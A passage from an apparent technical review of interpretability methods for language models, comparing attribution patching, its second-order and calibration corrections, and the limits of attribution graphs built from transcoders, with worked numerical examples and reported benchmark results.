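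Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 12 billion parameters. They assumed that a researcher would rank components by estimated effect size and then run exact patching in that order. Overestimating a component does little harm because exact patching reveals the error, but an underestimated component may never be tested. On a prompt about which country a city is in, recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. The evidence for cancellation was more mixed. Of the three neurons that GradDrop most clearly recovered, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as one would expect if paths were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among indirect paths. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because cancellation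 affects different components on different prompts.

They also devised a check for large effects that the ranking might have missed. It patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and compares the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. If the effects of patching several components roughly add up, these differences give an upper confidence bound on the largest effect among the low-ranked components.

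### Weak agreement on individual edges

Early evidence that these errors can be large came from research on circuits, the small subnetworks that carry out particular tasks. A circuit consists of components and edges, which carry one component's output into another. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores each edge by multiplying the change in the activation that passes along it by the gradient at the receiving end. On a task about completing the documentation of Python functions, these scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects measured by exact patching of each edge (R² = 0.27).

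Syed and colleagues concluded from the fitted line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope is weak evidence for that. A least-squares slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or about 0.52, so the standard deviations must have been almost equal, and the weak correlation accounts for the low slope. The evidence of overestimation is better for a few extreme edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually changed the activations on those edges, the output changed fastest at the start and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial rate of change exaggerated the full effect.

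Despite these errors, EAP did better than ACDC, which patches edges exactly, at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand on two of three tasks. This is possible because finding a circuit's edges only requires separating the few large effects from the many near zero.

### A measure with zero gradient

Some output measures make attribution patching fail completely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's original next-token probabilities p with the probabilities q after a patch:

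KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

The KL divergence between the clean and patched output distributions is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers like it for exact patching because it works for any task and doesn't require them to specify right and wrong answers. But the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, where the gradient of a smooth function is also zero. Attribution patching at the clean run therefore gives every component a score of zero, whatever its true effect.

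Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and a patch changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence from the original output is 0.51, but the first-order estimate is 0 because the gradient of the divergence is zero at that output. The same patch changes the logit difference by 2.2, and the gradient of the logit difference need not be zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific measures like this one. Including the second-order term also detects the change in KL divergence, but the divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether the patch favoured the right answer.

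### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a line between two inputs, also works for patches. If a researcher moves a single activation gradually from a to a + δ, keeping the rest of the input fixed, then

exact effect = δ · (average of ∇M along the path)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the only error comes from computing the average from a limited number of points. In the example M = a − 1.5a², the gradient is 1 − 3a. Its average between 0 and 1 is −0.5, which matches the exact effect.

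This method requires a lot of computation because each component needs its own path. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so using ten points on each head's path takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one GPU for one task.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed a much faster version, EAP-IG. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts (the model's input vectors for their tokens) in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. Five blends are enough in practice, and the same five are used to score every edge. Many of the blends lie outside the flat region around the original prompt, so EAP-IG can detect effects that EAP misses because of saturation. It also works with KL divergence, since the gradient at a blended prompt generally isn't zero.

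However, blending the prompts changes all the activations together, so EAP-IG no longer estimates the effect of changing one edge while the rest of the prompt stays the same. In GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLPs, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching effects on each of six tasks, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller, and its ranking of the full list of edges matched the exact ranking less well than EAP's did. Its advantage was among roughly the top 50 edges.

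Hanna and colleagues tested circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG by replacing the activations on all other edges with values from a contrasting prompt and checking whether the model still performed the task. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which EAP-IG scored highly. On indirect object identification (IOI), where the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on exact patching scores quickly exceeded 80%.

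Researchers still regularly use EAP-IG to remedy saturation, for instance in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which looks for the parts of language models behind their overstated confidence. *EAP-GP* (2025) argues that a straight line between two prompts can also pass through flat regions, and replaces it with a path that depends on the model's gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG also need a contrasting prompt aligned token by token with the original, which many tasks lack.

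### Softmax redistribution

A feature can have a near-zero gradient without any error in the approximation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head with attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Removing the score for the first position shifts all its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only after removing the scores for both positions, when it falls to 0.

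The general formula shows why the gradient vanishes. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on position j, and gⱼ the rate at which the output z responds to that weight. The gradient with respect to the score aⱼ, before the softmax, is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × sum over other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If all the positions with substantial weight have the same influence on the output, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are zero for those positions. The other positions have tiny weights, so their terms add very little. The gradient is then close to zero even if the head as a whole matters a lot.

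In the saturation example, exact patching revealed an effect that the gradient missed. Here exact patching of a single score also finds no effect, so a better approximation to single patches would not help. Edin and colleagues instead modify the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of changing several scores together. Their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the weight over more positions so that the differences don't all vanish. It also holds the model's normalisation factors fixed.

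GIM's third change corrects double counting, which is a true error of linear approximation. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the same activation X. If the query is 4X and the key is 5X, the score is 20X². Changing X from 3 to 0 lowers the score from 180 to 0, but the gradient at X = 3 is 120, so the linear estimate is a drop of 360. GIM halves the gradient, which gives the correct drop of 180. Including the second-order term gives the same result here, because it adds back 180.

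GIM achieved the best results on a benchmark for finding circuits, but when Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of patching heads one at a time, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Those comparisons covered only the five heads with the largest effects. In a smaller test over a broader set of heads in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM is designed to estimate joint effects, so it can't be expected to predict single ones reliably. The choice between GIM and attribution patching therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to estimate joint or single effects.

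### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. Computing the whole Hessian would be hopeless for a large model, but the correction needs only its product with δ. This takes two backward passes:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇M(a), keeping a record of the calculation.
2. Differentiate the single number g · δ with respect to a, which gives Hδ.

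Zhang and Wang's Hessian-vector-product (HVP) correction is half the dot product of δ with Hδ. The remaining error scales with the cube of the patch's size instead of its square, so the correction works best for small patches and can make the estimate worse for large ones. Zhang and Wang therefore split large patches into K equal steps, recompute the gradient and the correction at each step, and add up the results. The bound on the remaining error then falls in proportion to 1/K².

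The table applies these methods to the two examples from earlier: the quadratic output, and the attention weight that falls from 0.9997 to 0.5.

| Method | Quadratic output | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | −0.003 |
| One-step correction | −0.5 | −0.013 |
| Five-step correction | −0.5 | −0.476 |
| Exact effect | −0.5 | −0.500 |

One step completely corrects the error for the quadratic but hardly helps with saturation, where the curvature, like the slope, is close to zero. The problem still shows in the reliability score, which is about 4 for the attention weight because the correction, though tiny, is four times the estimate.

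Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The figures below are average errors on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of those effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact. In the year task, it continues "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Integrated Gradients used a separate ten-point path for each head.

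| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 | Years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M | Factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Factual | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
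| Gemma-2-2B | IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The corrections removed most of the error on IOI, except in Pythia-410M, where the patches were so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. They removed little of the error on the factual task.

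Most of the error on the factual task is unlikely to come from the linear approximation. Integrated Gradients along a separate path for each head should recover the exact effect, yet it leaves errors of 32% to 64%. Using more points doesn't seem to help. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was 18.5% with 35 points and 17.3% with ten. Some other difference between the estimates and the measurements must account for the rest, perhaps in the patches themselves or in numerical precision. If so, linearisation causes only about 5 to 11 percentage points of the factual errors in the three models where Zhang and Wang ran Integrated Gradients.

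Most heads have much smaller errors than the top five. Across all heads, the median relative error of attribution patching was between 4% and 8% in four models, and the one-step correction reduced it to about 1%.

A moderate error can still change which components a researcher studies. One GPT-2 head, which detects repeated words, had the seventh-largest exact effect on IOI (0.765). Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, but the curvature had the same direction as the gradient, so the estimate had the right sign but was too small.

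### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that the dominant error comes from the network downstream of the patched component rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. For attention heads, their method almost guarantees this result, because they patch a head's output, which then passes through a linear map into the residual stream. Any nonlinearity must therefore arise later.

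The conclusion is less secure for MLP neurons. A neuron applies a function f to its input z, and Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network with f″(z). The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger and had almost no correlation with f″(z) (r = 0.04). A correction of ½ f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction. But if M′ and M″ are the derivatives of the output with respect to the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

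curvature with respect to z = M′ × f″(z) + M″ × f′(z)²

The neuron's own contribution to the curvature is the first term, M′ × f″(z). The comparison left out M′, so it didn't test whether that contribution matters.

In Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35.4% when they patched neurons before the activation function f, and 6.2% when they patched them after it. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from f. It is therefore better to patch neurons after their activation function where possible, as Kramár and colleagues did for this reason.

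SAE features in the residual stream are an even easier case. Zhang and Wang estimated the effects of about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 on IOI. Plain attribution patching had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects, and the correction reduced the small average error by 81% to 86%. A few features with large effects can dominate a correlation, so the high correlation doesn't guarantee accuracy for every feature. But errors should be small because one feature is usually a small part of the activation, so removing it is a small change.

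### Choosing which estimates to check

Zhang and Wang recommend a procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix, which scores all components by attribution patching, flags those with a high reliability score R, and corrects only the flagged ones. On IOI in GPT-2, they report that correcting components with R of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the full benefit with 28% of the computation. That saving is doubtful for the one-step correction, because computing R exactly requires δᵀHδ, and the correction is half of that quantity. The procedure makes more sense if the flagged components then receive a multi-step correction or exact patching.

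R is a useful but imprecise warning sign. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut for computing R for many components at once, which takes one Hessian-vector product with every component patched together and divides the result among them. But this mixes interactions between components into each one's correction. If M = ab and both a and b start at 0, patching either one alone to 1 has no effect, yet the shortcut gives each a correction of ½. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured these interactions on IOI for all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B. For the median head, the interactions had a combined size 77 times that of the head's own curvature.

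### Learning the errors from exact measurements

Their alternative, Guided-AP, needs no second derivatives. It measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors it finds to correct the remaining estimates.

On a single prompt, the method depends on many components' errors having the same sign. Zhang and colleagues worked with all the MLP neurons in a layer (14,336 in Gemma-2-9B) and allowed 256 exact measurements per layer. They used 64 of these on neurons spaced evenly across the ranking of estimates. They then corrected the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the median error in this sample. The other 192 measurements replaced the largest remaining estimates with exact values.

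The researchers compared Guided-AP with using the same computing time only for exact measurements of the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's average error was lower by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, it was lower by 14% to 18%. Guided-AP takes its correction from a spread-out sample of neurons. When the researchers took the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings, because those neurons' errors were not typical of the rest.

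The errors tend to share a sign, but at least three quarters of them did so in only about half of the combinations of prompt and layer. They were also small before any correction. In Gemma-2-9B, plain attribution patching was off by 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Both methods identified nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction matters more for the sizes of effects, and for sums over many neurons, than for the top of the ranking. Errors that share a sign accumulate in a sum instead of tending to cancel the way errors with random signs do.

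If attribution patching overestimates a head's effect on one factual prompt, it tends to overestimate it on others too. Zhang and colleagues measured 1,600 effects on 50 calibration prompts for two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and calculated the average error for each measured head. Adding these errors to the heads' average estimates on 100 new prompts reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion, without exact measurements on those prompts. The researchers project that calibration saves more computation than it uses after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

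This kind of correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. On IOI in the Qwen2.5 model, the correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they used the size of the estimates to choose which heads to measure on each calibration prompt. A head's average error on prompts where its estimate is large may differ from its average error on all prompts, even in sign.

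## What attribution graphs measure and leave out

Attribution patching approximates a nonlinear model as linear, which introduces error. Attribution graphs instead use a substitute for the model that is linear on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced the method and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A graph's edges are exact for the substitute, so they avoid the approximation errors described in the previous section. But researchers usually reduce a graph to a ranking of its nodes, which discards the signs of the edges, and the substitute can respond to an intervention differently from the original model.

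### A linear substitute for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues first replaced all the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and let the resulting replacement model run on its own. With 10 million features, it chose the same next token as the 18-layer model on half of the test prompts. (They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.) Small errors in the transcoder build up from layer to layer, so to study a particular prompt they construct a local replacement model:

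1. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's features.
2. At every layer and token position, add a constant equal to the MLP's true output on this prompt minus the transcoder's output.
3. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

The constants in the local replacement model make its activations and logits on this prompt exactly match the original model's, however poor the transcoder is. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. An intervention moves the model away from that point, so the two models can then differ.

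Information still flows between token positions in the local replacement model. Each attention head copies from the positions it attended to in the original run, in proportions fixed at their original values.

### What an edge measures

After these steps, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation function, which sets the feature's activity to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. That input, called the preactivation, is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes plus a constant. Each contribution is an edge of the graph:

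edge from s to t = activity of s × virtual weight from s to t

The virtual weight is the rise in t's preactivation for each unit of s's activity. It sums all the linear routes from s to t, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads with fixed weights. If s has activity 3 and the virtual weight is 0.4, the edge is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and removing s lowers t's preactivation by 1.2 as long as nothing else responds.

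This is the calculation attribution patching makes for a zero ablation, with the model's nonlinear parts held constant. An edge therefore measures a direct effect. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that these values are exact only for the given attention patterns and normalisation factors.

Besides features, a graph has nodes for the input tokens, the logits of the most likely output tokens, and the constants added in step 2 (called error nodes). In Hanna and Ameisen's version, the value at a logit node is the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A feature that raises the logits for "an" and "a" equally can therefore have a high score in a graph for the "an" logit, even though it has no effect on the difference between the two logits.

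### From edges to a ranking

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important part, Ameisen and colleagues calculate an influence score for each node:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, or set the negative weights to zero.
2. Divide the edges entering each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix of shares A.
3. Multiply the shares along every path between two nodes and add up the paths.
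4. Take each node's total for the logit nodes, weighting each logit by its token's probability.

The third step has a compact form. A² contains all the two-step paths, A³ all the three-step paths, and so on, so the sum over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning then keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, and the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable and call the choice arbitrary. The node threshold greatly affects the size of the graph. For one acronym prompt, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27.

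### How the ranking loses the sign

Suppose three features P, Q and R have direct edges of −4, +3 and +1 to an output and no other connections. The absolute values of the edges sum to 8.

| Feature | Edge | Change in output if removed | Influence, using absolute values | Influence, with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −4 | +4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | +3 | −3 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| R | +1 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

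Ranking by absolute value puts P first, although P lowers the output. Someone who ablated P to weaken the output would strengthen it by 4. Setting negative weights to zero avoids this mistake, but it also reduces P's influence to zero, so pruning removes P from the graph even though it has the largest effect of any single feature.

Absolute values are a reasonable choice for pruning, because a strong negative edge helps explain the output as much as a strong positive one, and the pruned graph still records each edge's sign. The ranking misleads only if someone reads it as a list of the features that produce the output. That is an easy mistake because papers describe the score inconsistently. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) calls influence-based scores unsigned ranking strengths. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence as a signed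 contribution to the output, but selects features by summing absolute values.

Absolute values also hide cancellation between paths. Suppose feature u has an edge of +2 to the output and is also the only input to feature v, which has an edge of −2 to the output. A third feature, w, has an edge of +4. The absolute edges into the output again sum to 8, so the direct shares are 0.25 for u, 0.25 for v and 0.5 for w. The path through v adds another 1 × 0.25 to u's score, so u scores 0.5, the same as w, even though u's two paths cancel.

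| Feature | Influence | Change in output if removed |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 |
| v | 0.25 | +2 |
| w | 0.5 | −4 |

Removing u takes away its contribution of +2. It also reduces v to zero, which takes away v's contribution of −2, so the output doesn't change. Yet u ties with w for the highest influence. Setting negative weights to zero would still give u a third of the influence, because only its positive path would count.

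The scores also lose information about size. The shares entering a node always add up to 1, whether the node's preactivation comes from a few small edges or from large ones that nearly cancel. An influence of 0.5 therefore doesn't correspond to half of any quantity a researcher could measure in logits.

The graph contains the information that the ranking discards. Multiplying the signed virtual weights along each path and adding up the paths gives 2 − 2 = 0 for u, which is correct. This signed sum gives the exact effect of removing a feature in the local replacement model, provided that the removal doesn't push any other feature across its activation threshold.

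Cancellation can also make scores too low. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted attribution graphs to FLUX.1, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps. An image has about a thousand positions in this model, so they merge each feature's nodes across positions by summing the signed edges before taking absolute values. A feature with an edge of +5 at one position and −5 at another gets a merged edge of 0, whereas separate nodes would have counted both. Mazur and colleagues say this doesn't seem to have been a serious problem for the features they studied.

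### Effects through attention

Because the graph holds the attention weights fixed, it can't represent a feature's effect on where a head attends. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the "Sally" logit, and the model does copy the name from there. But the graph doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it came after an earlier "Aunt".

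The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". A feature can therefore rank low because it has almost no influence in the graph, yet still decide the answer.

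Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial remedy four months later. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the activations at the two positions. If an SAE writes each of these as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over i and j of aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

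Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i at the attending position, bⱼ is the activity of feature j at the position it may attend to, dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions, and W is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so a researcher can trace an edge to the heads that contribute to it, and then to the features that influenced where those heads attended.

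In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by scaling down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at the "Sally" token, but only where those features affected the heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In French, Haiku gives "grand" (large) as the opposite of "petit" (small). Suppressing the features for "opposite" in the same selective way made it predict words such as "peu" and "faible", which are closer to "petit" in meaning. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to positions where a "correct answer" feature was active, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer.

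Kamath and colleagues had to steer between 3% and 10% of all heads to get these effects. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise make up for the loss.

The effects of removing single features don't add up when the features contribute to a score in pairs. If one pair contributes 6, removing either feature lowers the score by 6, and so does removing both, so adding the two single effects counts the pair's contribution twice. Gradient attributions count a product twice for the same reason. The method also explains a head's scores but not its attention weights, which depend on the scores at all positions through the softmax. And it uses SAEs on the residual stream in place of transcoders, so attributions that pass through an MLP are no longer linear. The extended graph covers attention but reintroduces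 some of the approximation error that transcoders were meant to avoid. Not all later studies have adopted it. Hanna and Ameisen kept attention fixed in 2026, as did Mazur and colleagues.

### Error nodes and inactive features

An error node represents what the transcoder failed to capture. It has edges to other nodes but no inputs, so the graph treats it as a constant. In the real model, this error depends on earlier computation and changes when a researcher ablates an earlier feature. The influence the graph assigns to earlier features therefore omits any effect that passes through the error node.

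Error nodes limit some graphs much more than others. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where Haiku's refusal of a malware request with scrambled letters came from, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. In Mazur and colleagues' pruned graphs, features accounted for 84% of the preactivation being explained when it belonged to a text feature, but only 46% when it belonged to an image feature. Error nodes made up 30% in the image case, a figure that includes features the researchers left out to save computation. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with colleagues from five organisations that had replicated or extended the method, report that in many cases error nodes are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits at all.

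Two standard scores measure this problem. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths to the output that start at input tokens rather than error nodes. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Ameisen and colleagues calculate both scores from the unsigned matrix, so neither measures whether the graph gets the sign of an effect right.

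An attribution graph contains only the features that are active on the prompt, so it omits inactive features entirely. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one source and −6 from another. Its preactivation is −1, so it is inactive and has no node. If a researcher ablates the second source, the preactivation rises to 5, the feature switches on, and everything that depends on it may change. This effect can't be predicted from the original graph's edges, because none of them connect to the feature.

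Haiku has a mechanism of this kind, in which "can't answer" features are active by default and features for familiar people and facts turn them off. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph doesn't show that the answer depended on their being off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown names, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. A researcher who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. Without such a suspicion, finding the right features among tens of millions is an unsolved problem, and Lindsey and colleagues list the search for important suppressive edges among the field's open questions.

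### Same outputs, different mechanism

A transcoder learns to match the MLPs' outputs, but it may do so through different intermediate steps than the model uses. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contains a seven-step path in which Copenhagen features in successive layers each activate the next. A cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but if the real model relies on the chain, ablating one of its middle steps would have an effect that the graph doesn't represent.

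Addition may be another example. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task look more like a lookup table, with separate features for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both descriptions might fit the model's behaviour on each prompt, but they could predict different results for an intervention that moves a number part of the way along the helix.

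The mismatch can get worse if the model changes after the transcoder is trained. Friedman and Song edited Gemma-2-2B's weights to change single facts, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and kept using the original transcoder. The median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly moved on prompts about other facts, so the transcoder became unreliable exactly where the model had changed. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model didn't help. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so it would have been a poor warning sign.

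### Why some edges are bound to pass

Researchers test a graph by intervening on the original model, but this is awkward for cross-layer features, which write to many layers. If a researcher adds such a feature's direction at each layer as the model runs, the later MLPs respond to the earlier additions, and the feature's effect may be counted twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, hold the outputs at those values, and let the model run normally afterwards. Attention stays fixed throughout. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, changing a feature in layer 1 may affect another feature in layer 3, but at least some of the effects of that second change are lost because the outputs of layers 4 and 5 are already set. The measured effect is therefore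 between a direct and a total effect, depending on where the range ends.

With attention fixed, constrained patching and the graph use the same weights to compute one feature's direct effect on another, so an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. Confirmation is guaranteed if the patching range ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input. The informative tests are of longer chains, in which feature X excites feature Y, Y excites Z, and Z raises a logit. The shared weights make the effect on Y nearly certain, but not the effects on Z and the logit.

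### How well influence predicts ablation

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. They compared each feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect that ablating the first had on the second's activity, and found an average rank correlation of 0.72. They used a range of three layers, which they describe as arbitrary. Few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect.

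This is good evidence about the order of the effects but not about their sign. Influence is unsigned, so the researchers took the absolute value of each ablation effect before comparing the two. The comparison therefore doesn't distinguish a feature that excites another from one that suppresses it by the same amount.

Their test of effects on the output has the same limitation. They measured how far ablating each feature moved the model's next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is never negative. Influence predicted the size of the movement better than the direct edges to the logits did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity did. Summing over indirect paths thus adds information about which features matter, but it doesn't show whether an ablation will make the answer more or less likely.

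The evidence on direction comes from case studies. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of similar features in Haiku to the negative of their normal activity. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the computation of the last digit but left the estimate of the total mostly intact, as the graph implied. Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

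The intervention tests in the case studies were fairly easy to pass. The researchers changed several features at once, usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output. In the graph for an acronym, reversing the "say _A" feature hardly affected the logit, and producing the expected drop took a factor of −5. So the case studies support claims about the direction of an effect when groups of features are changed strongly. The graphs also imply much finer predictions, about every feature at every layer, and those remain mostly untested.

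### How errors grow with depth

In a broader test that did not use the ranking, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then measured how similar the resulting changes in activations were. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4.

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 differ by at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 on this measure, however one scales them. Nearly all the error after one layer therefore comes from the direction of the change, and its size is about right. Over more layers, the direction gradually becomes less accurate, while the errors in size can become what Ameisen and colleagues call catastrophic, especially with larger transcoders. They suspect the cause is the substitute model's fixed normalisation factors, which can't adjust as the original model's do when an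 intervention makes the residual stream larger.

The researchers held attention fixed in the original model too, so the comparison leaves out errors due to attention. An ordinary ablation, in which attention can change, would probably agree less well. A graph should therefore be most reliable for effects a few layers away and least reliable for an early feature's effect on the output, which is often the effect of most interest.

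Long-range effects can still go the way a graph implies. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must choose "an" before it can say "accountant". In Qwen-3 models, the graphs contained features for the planned word that fed into features for "say a/an". Ablating the planning features made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five on prompts where the model had failed made it much more likely. When the researchers held all other features fixed to isolate direct effects, the effects were much weaker and amplification hurt as often as it helped, so much of the original effect depended on the indirect path in the graph.

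However, the planning features carried only a small share of the total influence. Hanna and Ameisen think most of the influence flows through features that promote articles in general, raising both "a" and "an". Those features rank high because the graph explains the logit for "an" rather than the difference between the logits for "an" and "a". When the right answer was "a", ablating or amplifying the planning features had almost no effect.

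### Tests from 2026

Friedman and Song patched nodes one at a time on eight edited facts in Gemma-2-2B and found, as Ameisen and colleagues had, that patching a single node rarely changes the logit, because the transcoder splits a concept across several features. Patching whole groups of nodes had large effects. On 24 facts, they compared the top 5% of nodes by influence with an equal number chosen by their own method, which combines influence with the change in activity after an edit.

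| Aim of the intervention | Top nodes by influence | Nodes from Circuit-Diff |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the logit of the old answer | −41.3 | −42.4 |
| Raise the logit of the new answer | +5.9 | +10.0 |

Influence did as well as the more elaborate method at finding features to suppress, but clearly worse at finding features to amplify. We can't assume the effect sizes are typical, because Friedman and Song report each group at the strength and range of layers that worked best for it.

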